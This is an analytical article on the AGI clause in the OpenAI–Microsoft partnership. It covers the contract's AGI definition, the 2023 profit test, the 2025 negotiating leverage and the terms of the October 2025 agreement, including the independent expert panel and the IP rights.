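# The 2025 OpenAI–Microsoft renegotiation and the expert panel to verify AGI

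## What the contract said about AGI before 2025

On 28 October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have built artificial general intelligence (AGI). Such a claim had financial consequences because, since 2019, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology had depended on AGI not having arrived. On 27 April 2026, the companies amended their agreement again and made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) took this to mean that the AGI clause was dead.

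"AGI clause" is shorthand for the terms under which Microsoft's rights would shrink once OpenAI reached AGI. Most of what outsiders know about those terms comes from OpenAI's summaries, leaks to reporters and, since 2026, exhibits in a lawsuit. These sources agree on the outline but differ on several details that would have mattered a great deal in a dispute.

### The investments and the licence

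OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In 2019 its leaders, who needed money for computing and staff, created a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their stake, which Fortune (2019) put at 100 times for the subsidiary's first backers, and the nonprofit had the claim on anything beyond that. The nonprofit's board still controlled the subsidiary, so investors were buying a share of future profits but no right to run the company.

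Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, with an option to invest a second billion. In exchange it got exclusive rights to supply OpenAI's cloud computing and a commercial licence to its technology. The news site GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, dates the next deal, for up to $2 billion, to March 2021. Neither company disclosed it until January 2023, when Microsoft announced a further $10 billion. The total came to about $13 billion. *Are Microsoft and OpenAI becoming full-on frenemies?* (Goldman, 2024) pointed out that much of the 2023 money was computing on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, rather than cash.

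Microsoft never had a seat on OpenAI's board, but it could veto some decisions. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, which GeekWire found among the exhibits, gave investors approval rights over "Major Decisions" such as a change in the company's structure. Votes were in proportion to money contributed, and Microsoft had contributed 85 percent.

From the start, the licence to Microsoft covered only pre-AGI technology. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, explained the reasoning in the July 2019 announcement. OpenAI needed a lot of capital for computing power, but building a product, the obvious way to raise it, would have changed the organisation's focus. OpenAI would instead "license some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling them (OpenAI, 2019). Brockman told Fortune that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology,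 and that it would refuse if a licence conflicted with its mission.

### What counted as AGI, and who decided

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The 2019 contract uses almost the same words, defining it as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The 36-page agreement became public in May 2026 as an exhibit in Musk v. Altman, and Lopatto and Field (2026) quoted the definition in their coverage of the trial for The Verge. The only difference is that the contract uses the singular. Under the charter's plural, a collection of specialised systems might qualify together, while the contract seems to require a single system that meets the definition alone. It is unclear whether the drafters intended this distinction.

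The definition is serviceable as a mission statement but hard to apply as a contract term. Reuters' column on the clause, *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, raises some of the difficulties: which people the system has to outperform, whether anyone can measure this before the system is at work in the real economy, what happens if legal or ethical worries slow its use, and how to put an economic value on many jobs. Brockman's post announcing the deal had also described AGI differently, as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert and master more fields than any one human. A system could meet either description without meeting the other. It might know more than any scholar but be unable to run a project for a month without help, or it might do most paid work better than the people now doing it without reaching world-expert level in any field.

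Because the definition is so loose, a lot depends on who applies it. OpenAI said that its nonprofit board would. CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quoted OpenAI's website as saying, "The board determines when we've attained AGI". OpenAI has since rewritten that page and removed the sentence. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* also describes the board as having had sole authority to declare AGI. The Verge's report on the exhibit covers the definition but not the procedure, so the best public evidence of the board's role is still OpenAI's own account, which is a summary rather than contract language.

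The board exercised its independence in November 2023, when it fired OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, without consulting Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. According to GeekWire, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, heard the news 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did. Altman returned within days, and Microsoft did much to bring him back, including offering to hire him and much of his staff. But the board could presumably have declared AGI without consulting Microsoft, too.

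Accounts differ on what Microsoft stood to lose from such a declaration. OpenAI said the AGI system would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft", as Goldman quoted it in 2024, which suggests that Microsoft would keep its rights to the earlier models. GeekWire similarly reports that a declaration would have cut Microsoft off from future models. Willison describes a broader loss, with Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology becoming "null and void", and Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* says a declaration would have ended Microsoft's access. The difference is large because Microsoft had built OpenAI's models into its own products. On the narrow reading, it could go on selling what it had but would gradually fall behind, while the broad reading would require it to replace the models at once. OpenAI's wording deserves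 more weight here, since OpenAI was a party to the contract and the later descriptions are mostly one-line summaries.

### The profit test of 2023

When Microsoft invested again in 2023, the companies added a second test, called "sufficient AGI". The test was secret until The Information reported in December 2024 on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. According to the passage Willison quotes, under the 2023 agreement AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had built systems with "the ability to generate" the full profits owed to its first backers, including Microsoft. Those profits were about $100 billion, according to the documents.

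The test was whether OpenAI had systems capable of earning $100 billion in profit, not whether it had already earned the money. The common summary, "AGI means $100 billion in profit", leaves out that distinction. The evidence would have been some kind of forecast of what the systems could do, who would pay for them, and how much would be left after running costs. OpenAI's revenue, before any costs, was $2 billion in 2023 and more than $20 billion in 2025, according to GeekWire, so a test of profits already earned would have put the question off for many years. A test of capability could have come up much sooner, with much more room for argument, because competent accountants can disagree about a forecast far more easily than about money already in the bank.

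The profit test makes more sense as investor protection than as a theory of intelligence. Under the capped structure, investors' claims ended once they had received their maximum return. They would have feared that OpenAI might announce AGI early and keep the valuable technology for itself before they had been paid in full. The test addressed this by recognising AGI, for the contract's purposes, only when the technology could generate enough profit to pay investors that maximum. In a 2023 passage that Willison reproduces, the columnist Matt Levine imagined a happy outcome in which OpenAI's board writes investors a cheque for their capped return, says "bye", and goes back to running the company for humanity.

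Microsoft's numbers fit this reading. In a January 2023 memo to the company's board, its president, Brad Smith, projected a return of $92 billion on the $13 billion investment, as GeekWire reported from Nadella's testimony in May 2026. That is close to the $100 billion in OpenAI's documents. The testimony also described a footnote in the memo, according to which the figure would grow by 20 percent a year from 2025, enough to double in about four years. That growth may have applied to what investors could claim, and the profit test may have followed their claims, but both are guesses. If both are right, the profit required for sufficient AGI was due to rise every year, and $100 billion was its level at one point in time.

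The least clear part of the clause is how the profit test related to the older definition. According to press accounts from the summer of 2025, OpenAI's board could decide by itself that the company had reached AGI in the charter's sense, and Microsoft could contest this only in court. Sufficient AGI, which was the profit test, required Microsoft's acceptance, which it could not unreasonably withhold. The accounts disagree on whether the tests were separate triggers, each with its own effect on Microsoft's rights, or joint conditions that OpenAI had to meet before Microsoft lost the rights at stake in the clause.

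The Information's phrase "only when" favours the joint reading because it makes the profit test a necessary condition. But the phrase is a reporter's paraphrase, and in 2024, after the 2023 agreement, OpenAI was still telling the public that its board determined when it had reached AGI, without mentioning profits. Both statements can be true if the board made the first decision and the profit test governed what followed from it. The board could have acted alone if the triggers were separate, at the risk of a lawsuit, whereas under joint conditions its declaration would have achieved little until OpenAI could also show Microsoft a credible path to $100 billion.

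### The limit on Microsoft's own work

The third part of the clause restricted Microsoft's freedom to develop AGI itself. Indirect evidence for this comes from the October 2025 announcement, in which OpenAI wrote that Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI", which suggests that Microsoft had not always been free to do so. Reports disagree on how far the old restriction went. Some describe a ban on all AGI work, others a ban only on using OpenAI's intellectual property for it, and others a limit on the size of the models Microsoft could train.

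Microsoft's behaviour doesn't settle the matter. In March 2024 it set up a division called Microsoft AI under Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI lab DeepMind, and it paid $650 million for the rights to the intellectual property of his previous company, Inflection. Goldman wrote that May that Microsoft was reportedly preparing a very large model of its own, known internally as MAI-1, to compete with OpenAI's. None of this would have broken a ban on AGI, since a company can train a competitive language model without calling it AGI or aiming at it. A ceiling on model size would have constrained Microsoft more day to day, because it would have applied to any model Microsoft trained, whatever its stated purpose.

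### Why OpenAI wanted the clause, and why Microsoft agreed

OpenAI's stated reason for the clause followed from its mission. If AGI was going to be the most important technology in history, as Brockman wrote in 2019, then its economic benefits had to be "widely shared", and a permanent licence to one profit-driven company would have made that hard to promise. The newsletter item *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent* says the clause was meant to prevent the commercial exploitation or abuse of emerging AI capabilities. The protection was limited because it did not cover technology short of AGI and would take effect only once AGI was reached. In 2020 Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released that year, and Musk complained on Twitter that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". The AGI clause was OpenAI's main contractual answer to that charge.

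The Reuters column argues that this was "probably an easy concession to make at the time" for Microsoft. That is the columnist's inference, but emails in the court record make it plausible. Harry Shum, then Microsoft's head of AI research, had visited OpenAI around the start of 2017 and "was not able to see any immediate breakthrough in AGI". In June 2019 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" on seeing how far Google was ahead in training models. Nadella forwarded the email to the finance chief, Amy Hood, to explain why he wanted the investment. Hood noted that OpenAI's profit cap was larger than 90 percent of public companies, so hardly a constraint, and that if OpenAI succeeded the real money would come from Azure revenue. None of these emails discusses the AGI clause directly. But Microsoft expected to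 earn its return by renting out computers and needed to catch up with Google in the next few years, so it probably had little reason to fight over a technology that had not seemed close to its own head of AI research.

The same concession looked different once Microsoft depended on OpenAI. In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI, Nadella wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had let Microsoft supply the software for its personal computers, and Microsoft had outgrown it. Testifying four years later, Nadella called the investment a "one-way door". Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, so it had diverted scarce computing from its own AI teams and was, he said, "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI".

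## How the AGI clause became leverage in 2025

OpenAI and Microsoft depended on each other. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its capped-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company legally bound to weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests, but it needed Microsoft's approval. A PBC could issue ordinary shares, which would make it easier to raise money and eventually go public. GeekWire reported that Michael Wetter, who leads corporate development at Microsoft, acknowledged at the Musk trial that Microsoft had at one point contributed 98 percent of the for-profit's capital and held effective approval rights over major transactions.

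Microsoft had leverage because OpenAI needed its consent to the conversion. OpenAI, in turn, could threaten to declare AGI or to ask regulators to investigate Microsoft.

OpenAI hoped to end Microsoft's exclusive right to distribute its models through the cloud and to reduce the 20 percent share of revenue it paid Microsoft, according to reporting by The Information summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft increasingly mistrust each other as tensions rise*. OpenAI's internal projections showed that the 20 percent share would bring Microsoft more than $35 billion by 2030. Microsoft wanted a large stake in the new company and access to OpenAI's technology that would continue after their contract ended in 2030 and after AGI arrived. Nadella later testified that access to the technology had been central to Microsoft's willingness to invest, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman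 day 9 Microsoft OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership* (2026).

### Why OpenAI was short of time

OpenAI already had a two-year deadline for restructuring when SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, agreed in March 2025 to lead a $40 billion funding round. That round brought the deadline forward to the end of 2025.

Press reports disagreed on what OpenAI would lose by missing the year-end deadline. CNBC's *OpenAI funding round could be cut by $10 billion* (2025) put the loss at $10 billion, while Reuters' *OpenAI must complete for-profit transition by year-end to raise full $40 billion* (2025) reported that SoftBank could halve the round to $20 billion. The terms in SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) explain the difference. SoftBank would invest $10 billion in April and up to $30 billion more in December, provided OpenAI had by then completed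 "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall". A waterfall determines who gets paid from a company's profits and in what order, so OpenAI had to replace its capped structure. If it failed, SoftBank would invest only $10 billion in December, reducing its total commitment from $40 billion to $20 billion.

The smaller estimate takes the other investors into account. SoftBank planned to pass $10 billion of the full $40 billion on to co-investors and pay $30 billion itself. If OpenAI missed the deadline, co-investors could still add $10 billion to SoftBank's $20 billion, for a total of $30 billion. OpenAI therefore stood to lose $10 billion if the co-investors stayed in and $20 billion if they all dropped out. CNBC's unnamed source listed Microsoft among the co-investors.

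The deadline was slightly flexible, since SoftBank's terms allowed for early 2026 "in certain circumstances". People close to OpenAI also expected investors to keep their commitments through a delay, according to Criddle, Kinder and colleagues (2025), in *Microsoft prepared to walk away from high-stakes OpenAI talks*, a Financial Times report. But money that OpenAI had already raised was also at risk. According to the same report, investors in its last two rounds had agreed to terms under which their equity would become debt if the conversion failed, and they could claim some of their money back if OpenAI delayed or abandoned it. The attorneys general of Delaware and California also had to approve the conversion, so OpenAI needed to settle with Microsoft well before December.

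### The dispute from June to September

On 16 June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour, which they saw as a "nuclear option". They might ask federal regulators to review the contract for antitrust violations while running a public campaign. Reuters noted that the Journal cited unnamed people familiar with the matter (Nishant and Gomes, 2025, *OpenAI executives have discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behavior, WSJ reports*).

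The Journal's sources also described a dispute over Windsurf, a coding startup that OpenAI planned to buy for $3 billion. Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI gave it access to all of OpenAI's intellectual property, but OpenAI didn't want it to get Windsurf's technology because Microsoft sold a competing coding assistant, GitHub Copilot. The companies also disagreed about how much of the PBC Microsoft would own, according to passages that the technology writer M.G. Siegler quoted in *OpenAI and Microsoft Risk Open War*. Meanwhile, OpenAI was trying to reduce Microsoft's control over its computing, and in May it had signed a deal to use Google's cloud.

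In a joint statement, the companies replied that they had a "long-term" and "productive" partnership and were optimistic about building together "for years to come". They gave the same statement to the Financial Times that week and to Reuters the week after.

Two days after the Journal's story, unnamed people with knowledge of Microsoft's plans told Criddle and colleagues that the company was prepared to abandon the talks and rely on its existing contract until 2030. One person close to Microsoft said it was "happy with the current contract", while a person close to OpenAI thought Microsoft was "just making OpenAI sweat". The existing contract gave Microsoft 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue until the payments reached $92 billion, and another source asked what Microsoft would get for giving up that income. The two sides had discussed giving Microsoft a stake of between 20 and 49 percent. The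 people who described Microsoft's plans also stressed that it was negotiating in good faith and that the companies were meeting every day.

The AGI clause became the focus of coverage on 25 June, when The Information published *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation*. Microsoft wanted OpenAI to remove the clause, and OpenAI had so far refused, according to a summary in Reuters' *Microsoft and OpenAI dueling over artificial general intelligence, The Information reports* (2025). The companies had discussed replacing AGI with artificial superintelligence, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*. This higher threshold would have nominally kept the clause while delaying its effect.

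The Journal, again citing unnamed sources, reported around then that OpenAI executives had discussed declaring AGI, and so invoking the clause, by releasing an AI coding agent that surpassed an advanced human programmer. Altman reportedly believed that OpenAI was close to being able to declare AGI. Landymore writes in *Nonsensical Benchmark Hacking*, an article on the Journal's findings, that Microsoft seemed to worry that OpenAI would do so in bad faith.

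In late June, Wired reported on an unpublished OpenAI research paper that could have made such a declaration harder. "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities" proposed a five-step scale instead of a single threshold for AGI. A system at the lowest level could use language fluently and do a wide range of tasks at least as well as a beginner. A system one level up could do tasks that might take a trained expert an hour. The September 2024 draft put many of OpenAI's models of the time at the lowest level.

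Microsoft could have used a published scale against OpenAI. If the board had declared AGI on the strength of a coding agent, Microsoft's lawyers could have shown a judge a paper in which OpenAI's own researchers described several levels of capability that the agent had not reached. Without fixed levels, the board had much more room to interpret a vague definition in its own favour. OpenAI denied that it had held the paper back to protect the Microsoft partnership. The timing fits either explanation, because researchers often abandon drafts and the companies were already negotiating over the restructuring in the second half of 2024.

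The tone improved over the summer. In July, Bloomberg's *Microsoft nears OpenAI agreement for ongoing tech access* (2025) cited unnamed people familiar with the negotiations who described advanced talks on letting Microsoft use OpenAI's latest technology even after AGI. Some thought an agreement could come within weeks, while others warned of new obstacles.

The companies did not announce a tentative deal until 11 September. In a three-sentence joint statement, they said they had signed a "non-binding memorandum of understanding" and were still working on a definitive agreement, but disclosed no terms (OpenAI, 2025). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Microsoft reach an understanding over ongoing contract negotiations* (2025) noted that the fate of the AGI clause remained uncertain. The companies signed the definitive agreement on 28 October, and Microsoft supported the recapitalization. SoftBank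 paid the last $22.5 billion of its commitment on 26 December, according to its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

### How strong was the threat to declare AGI?

Under the AGI clause, a single vote of OpenAI's board could apparently end Microsoft's access to the most valuable technology in the industry. The clause was OpenAI's strongest source of leverage only if the board could declare AGI alone and the declaration would survive a lawsuit. The declaration also had to hurt Microsoft more than OpenAI, and Microsoft had to believe that OpenAI might make it.

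The board could probably declare AGI in the charter's sense on its own, but passing the profit test added in 2023 required Microsoft's agreement. According to Landymore, passing that test would have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and let OpenAI sell its products through other cloud companies. If so, the board needed Microsoft's cooperation to gain the freedom to sell elsewhere, which was one of the things OpenAI most wanted. Acting alone, the board could at most have cut Microsoft off from whatever it declared to be AGI.

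A lawsuit would have been the bigger problem. The contract's definition of AGI covered most economically valuable work, and programming is a small part of that. It would not have been enough for OpenAI to argue that an agent able to write any software could soon automate most other jobs, because the definition describes what a system already does. OpenAI's better argument would have been that the contract left the decision to its board, so a court should ask only whether the board had acted in good faith. Even then, a declaration made during a fight over Microsoft's stake would have looked like a bargaining tactic. Some Microsoft executives had opposed the clause from the start as "arbitrary and unenforceable", the Journal reported. The definition was so vague that it would have been hard to prove whether OpenAI had reached AGI.

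OpenAI also needed to avoid a long case, even one it would eventually win. Musk's suit against the two companies, already under way in 2025, did not reach closing arguments until May 2026. A dispute with Microsoft on a similar schedule would have run well past SoftBank's deadline.

The costs are harder to compare. Products such as Copilot depended on OpenAI's models, and the person close to OpenAI who spoke to the Financial Times argued that Microsoft needed OpenAI's technology to keep up with Google and Meta. Wetter testified that Microsoft's investments, infrastructure and hosting would total "upwards of $100 billion" by June 2026, compared with about $9.5 billion in direct revenue up to March 2025.

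But on the narrower reading of the old clause, most of Microsoft's loss would have come gradually, giving it some time to find replacements. It had already begun to do so in May 2025, when it started offering its cloud customers Grok, a model from Musk's company xAI, and Nadella expected leading models to become commodities. OpenAI would have felt the consequences within months, because Microsoft would hardly have approved the restructuring of a company that had just cut it off. Altman and his finance chief were also complaining that OpenAI was short of computing power, which made it a bad time to fall out with its main supplier.

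Microsoft had reason to doubt the threat that OpenAI would declare AGI. Nadella had said in February that "self-claiming some AGI milestone" was "just nonsensical benchmark hacking", and his own test for AGI was far more demanding. If Microsoft's leaders thought that AGI would not arrive before 2030, they could wait, because the existing contract would expire before the clause could hurt them. Microsoft could also withhold its consent without persuading a judge, while OpenAI would have had to defend a declaration in court. A Silicon Valley veteran close to Microsoft told the Financial Times that the company knew "this is not their problem to figure this out".

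Yet Microsoft pushed hard to remove the clause. The best explanation is that it feared a declaration of AGI even though it doubted that AGI was near. Even if Nadella was certain that a coding agent was not AGI, he might not have wanted to spend years proving it in court while customers wondered whether Copilot would keep its models. Microsoft also wanted a new licence lasting beyond 2030, and the longer the licence ran, the less Microsoft could rely on AGI being far off.

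Microsoft's veto also had limits, because its revenue share and investment would have suffered if OpenAI had run short of money. Wetter testified that Microsoft had never rejected an approval request, but this may mean only that OpenAI settled matters with Microsoft before making a formal request, as it was trying to do in 2025. Even without rejecting a request, Microsoft could do a lot of damage by delaying.

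On balance, Microsoft was in the stronger position, and OpenAI could gain more from the AGI clause by trading it away than by invoking it. Invoking it would have started a lawsuit at a very bad time, and OpenAI might well have lost. Giving up or weakening the clause was one of the few things OpenAI could offer that Microsoft badly wanted. This would also explain why OpenAI refused to drop the clause in June but was negotiating over Microsoft's access after AGI by July.

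### How strong was the antitrust threat?

An antitrust complaint was easier for OpenAI to make than a declaration of AGI, because a complaint required nobody's permission and no claim about OpenAI's technology. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two main US antitrust agencies, had already opened a broad investigation into Microsoft in 2024 and had examined Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. Microsoft had also shown that it would make concessions under this kind of pressure when it gave up its non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board in 2024 to address scrutiny in the US and UK.

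A complaint might have been hard to win. OpenAI would have been asking the government to object to exclusive terms it had accepted in exchange for billions of dollars. Its acceptance does not make the terms lawful, but it would have made OpenAI an awkward complainant. Regulators would then have decided what to investigate and how long to take. Axios' *Microsoft and OpenAI play high-stakes tug-of-war* (2025) called the idea a "risky gambit" because tighter oversight could fall on OpenAI. A long inquiry could also have alarmed the investors whose money depended on a quick restructuring.

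The threat probably mattered most in the negotiation over Microsoft's stake. Siegler argued that a larger stake would attract more attention from regulators, and that 49 percent would be a minority share only on paper. Microsoft therefore had a reason to settle for less even if OpenAI never filed a complaint. The Information reported on 17 June that OpenAI wanted Microsoft to give up its claim on future profits in exchange for a 33 percent stake, and later that month the Journal reported that Microsoft might accept 35 percent. Both figures again came from unnamed sources. If they were accurate, the two sides were two percentage points apart on the stake within weeks of the first reports of a "nuclear option".

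## What the October 2025 agreement gave each company

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft jointly announced that Microsoft's stake in the new company was "roughly 27 percent". They also gave a second figure, 32.5 percent, which is much closer to the figures reported that summer. The press had reported then that OpenAI was offering 33 percent and that Microsoft might accept 35.

### The stake

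Microsoft's 27 percent is its share of the whole company after the recapitalization, including the stakes held by employees, other investors and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the PBC. It is calculated on an "as-converted diluted basis", which means treating Microsoft's whole investment as ordinary shares and including shares that OpenAI may still have to issue, for example to employees with stock options. The companies valued the stake at about $135 billion, which implies that all of OpenAI was worth about $500 billion.

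The 32.5 percent figure excludes OpenAI's recent funding rounds. When a company sells new shares, each existing share becomes a smaller fraction of the company. If the new shares explain the whole gap, investors in those rounds held about 17 percent of OpenAI. The press figures from the summer may also have excluded those rounds, in which case Microsoft settled for roughly what OpenAI had offered.

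Microsoft's stake later fell again, from about 27 percent at the end of March 2026 to about 25 percent by 30 June, according to its quarterly and annual reports to the US securities regulator (*Form 10-Q*, 2026; *Form 10-K*, 2026). This did not make Microsoft poorer, because a smaller percentage of a more valuable company can be worth more. Accountants call the resulting profit a dilution gain. Microsoft recorded net gains of $6.5 billion on OpenAI for the year, mostly a dilution gain from the recapitalization, after net losses of $4.8 billion the year before.

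Ordinary shares also have no maximum return. The 2023 profit test had protected investors' claims to a capped return, so it now had little purpose. The announcement does not mention the test or make Microsoft's stake depend on AGI.

### The two kinds of IP

The agreement gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. OpenAI had previously said that AGI would fall outside Microsoft's licence. The post-AGI models would come "with appropriate safety guardrails", but the companies did not explain what those were or who would choose them. Guardrails could mean a filter on what users may ask or a refusal to let Microsoft run the model on its own machines, so the companies could end up in a serious dispute over the term. The rights did not cover OpenAI's consumer hardware.

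Microsoft's rights to research IP would end sooner, when the expert panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first. The companies defined research IP as "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems".

The companies also listed several things that were not research IP:

- model architecture, meaning a model's design
- model weights, the numbers a model learns in training
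- inference code, which runs a finished model
- finetuning code, which adapts a model to particular uses
- anything to do with data-centre hardware and software

Microsoft kept its rights to all of these, presumably through 2032, so it would still have what it needed to run and adapt OpenAI's models after the panel verified AGI.

Microsoft did have rights to research IP, though for a shorter time. Some press accounts got this wrong, including *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (Nolan, 2025), which reported that Microsoft would not have access to the weights and core architecture of any models considered "research".

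The mistake is understandable because the announcement is confusing. The companies gave "models intended for internal deployment or research only" as an example of research IP, then introduced their list of exclusions with the words "Beyond that". This most likely means that a model OpenAI never released would count as research IP, including its weights, and that Microsoft would lose its rights to that model once the panel verified AGI.

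This could have mattered a lot, because an AI company's strongest model is often unreleased. If OpenAI had reached AGI with an internal system and used it only for its own research, Microsoft's right to post-AGI models might not have covered it. If OpenAI had sold access to the system as a product, though, the longer-lasting rights would presumably have applied.

### What would have ended each right

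Microsoft kept three other terms from the earlier contract. OpenAI could not license the same IP to another company, had to run the API for its models on Azure, and had to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue.

| Right | What it gave Microsoft | End point in the joint announcement | End point on Microsoft's earnings call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and product IP | Use of OpenAI's models and products, including post-AGI models | End of 2032 | End of 2032 |
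| Research IP | Use of confidential methods and internal-only models | Panel verifies AGI or end of 2030, whichever is first | Not listed separately |
| Exclusive licence | No other company gets the same IP rights | AGI | AGI or end of 2030 |
| API exclusivity | Developers reach OpenAI's models through Azure | AGI | AGI or end of 2030 |
| Revenue share | A reported 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue | Panel verifies AGI | AGI or end of 2030 |

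The last column comes from Microsoft's earnings call the day after the announcement (Microsoft, 2025). Nadella told investors that the revenue share, the exclusive IP rights and API exclusivity would continue "until AGI or through 2030". The announcement gives no date for any of the three, so read literally, it would have required OpenAI to pay Microsoft a fifth of its revenue forever if AGI never came.

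Nadella's version is more plausible. The previous contract ran until 2030, and it would have been strange for OpenAI to accept a revenue share with no end date while it was trying to attract investors. Still, Microsoft filed the companies' joint announcement with the securities regulator on the day of the call, so investors received both versions on the same day.

The announcement is also inconsistent about whether the panel must verify AGI. Microsoft's research IP rights and the revenue share would end when the panel verified it, while exclusivity would last "until AGI". The companies probably meant exclusivity to depend on verification too. Otherwise OpenAI could have ended some of Microsoft's most valuable rights by declaring AGI without the panel's agreement.

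Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive with the amendment of April 2026. *What Microsoft’s 10-Q Says About OpenAI*, published on om.co, wrongly attributes the change to the October restructuring.

### Four hypothetical cases

The first three cases assume that the October 2025 terms had stayed in force.

If the panel had verified AGI in mid-2028, Microsoft would have lost its research rights, both forms of exclusivity and the revenue share two and a half years before the end of 2030. OpenAI could then have sold its models through Amazon's or Google's cloud and licensed them to Microsoft's competitors. But Microsoft could have kept using OpenAI's models and products, including the models in Copilot, for another four and a half years. It could also have used the AGI system itself during that time if OpenAI released it.

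Microsoft's easiest loss to estimate would have been its share of OpenAI's revenue. In spring 2026 that revenue was running at roughly $25 billion a year, according to om.co, so a 20 percent share over two and a half years would have been about $12.5 billion. The loss would have been much larger if OpenAI's revenue had kept growing. Microsoft would have recovered some of it as a shareholder, because OpenAI would have kept the money and Microsoft owned about a quarter of the company. Some payments might also have continued after verification, since the companies had agreed to spread them over "a longer period of time", but they did not explain how this would work.

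**If the panel had rejected a declaration in 2028,** all five rights would have continued. OpenAI would have gained nothing and might have lost something. According to the announcement, the limits on what Microsoft could build with OpenAI's IP applied "prior to AGI being declared", with no mention of verification. On a literal reading, even a rejected declaration would have lifted those limits. The contract may well have been worded more carefully than the announcement.

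**If OpenAI had not declared AGI by the end of 2030**, Microsoft's rights to research IP would have expired on schedule. If Nadella's dates are right, the revenue share and both forms of exclusivity would have ended at the same time. Microsoft would then have had non-exclusive use of OpenAI's models and products for two more years, as in the first case but later. If the announcement's wording is right, OpenAI would still have owed Microsoft a fifth of its revenue in 2031, and would have had a strong incentive to declare AGI then. A declaration after 2030 would therefore have mattered much only under the announcement's wording.

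If OpenAI's board had declared AGI in 2028 under the old contract, no panel would have reviewed the decision, and Microsoft would have had to go to court to contest it. By OpenAI's account of the old terms, Microsoft would have lost the AGI system but kept the earlier models, though broader accounts have it losing everything at once. The profit test might have delayed some or all of these losses. OpenAI had also said that AGI would fall outside its "other commercial terms" with Microsoft, so Microsoft might have received no share of the revenue from AGI.

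After October 2025, OpenAI still had good reasons to want a verified declaration of AGI. With one, it would have kept all its revenue, been free to sell its models anywhere and been able to hide its research methods from a competitor. But on Nadella's dates it would have got all of this at the end of 2030 anyway, so a declaration could only have brought these benefits forward, and would have been worth less each year.

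Under the agreement, Microsoft would no longer lose access to the models behind its products, or its claim on OpenAI's profits, when AGI arrived. OpenAI's board also could not end the revenue share or Microsoft's research rights by its own vote.

On the earnings call, a Morgan Stanley analyst asked whether AGI or any other foreseeable development could weaken Microsoft's position. Nadella replied that the new agreement "creates more certainty" about IP. He did not expect AGI as defined in the contract to be achieved "anytime soon", because he thought AI would remain "jagged" for a long time, excellent at some tasks and much weaker at others. Nadella had an obvious interest in reassuring investors, but if the contract still used a definition as broad as the 2019 one, uneven abilities would have made it harder to claim that a system met it.

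### Microsoft's freedom to build AGI

The agreement allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other companies. The old contract had restricted this and capped the size of Microsoft's models. Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called the cap "a big limitation" in an interview for *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025).

The one remaining restriction applied if Microsoft used OpenAI's IP to develop AGI before anyone had declared it. The resulting models would then be subject to compute thresholds. The companies said these thresholds were significantly larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time, but did not publish the numbers or the unit of measurement.

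The thresholds make sense as protection for OpenAI. Microsoft had access to OpenAI's research methods and far more money, so without a limit it could have applied those methods on a larger scale than OpenAI could afford and reached AGI first. A limit well above the computing used to train 2025 models would not have constrained Microsoft immediately, but it might have within a few years, since AI companies keep using more computing for training.

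Microsoft could have avoided the thresholds by using none of OpenAI's IP, but that might have been difficult to prove. Microsoft had years of access to OpenAI's technology, and an idea its researchers had picked up from OpenAI would be hard to tell apart from one they had come up with themselves.

Microsoft had started building its own models before the agreement. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes MAI-1 preview, released that autumn, as the company's first foundation model "trained end-to-end in-house". Microsoft also released a voice model and an image model around the same time.

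On 6 November 2025, nine days after the agreement, Suleyman announced the MAI Superintelligence Team. Its goal was "humanist superintelligence", by which he meant very advanced AI that always serves people. Goldman and Kahn considered the word "superintelligence" more marketing than science for now. The team included researchers hired from Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, and its chief scientist was Karén Simonyan, who had come from Inflection with Suleyman. Suleyman said Microsoft would need several years to become fully self-sufficient at the frontier of AI research.

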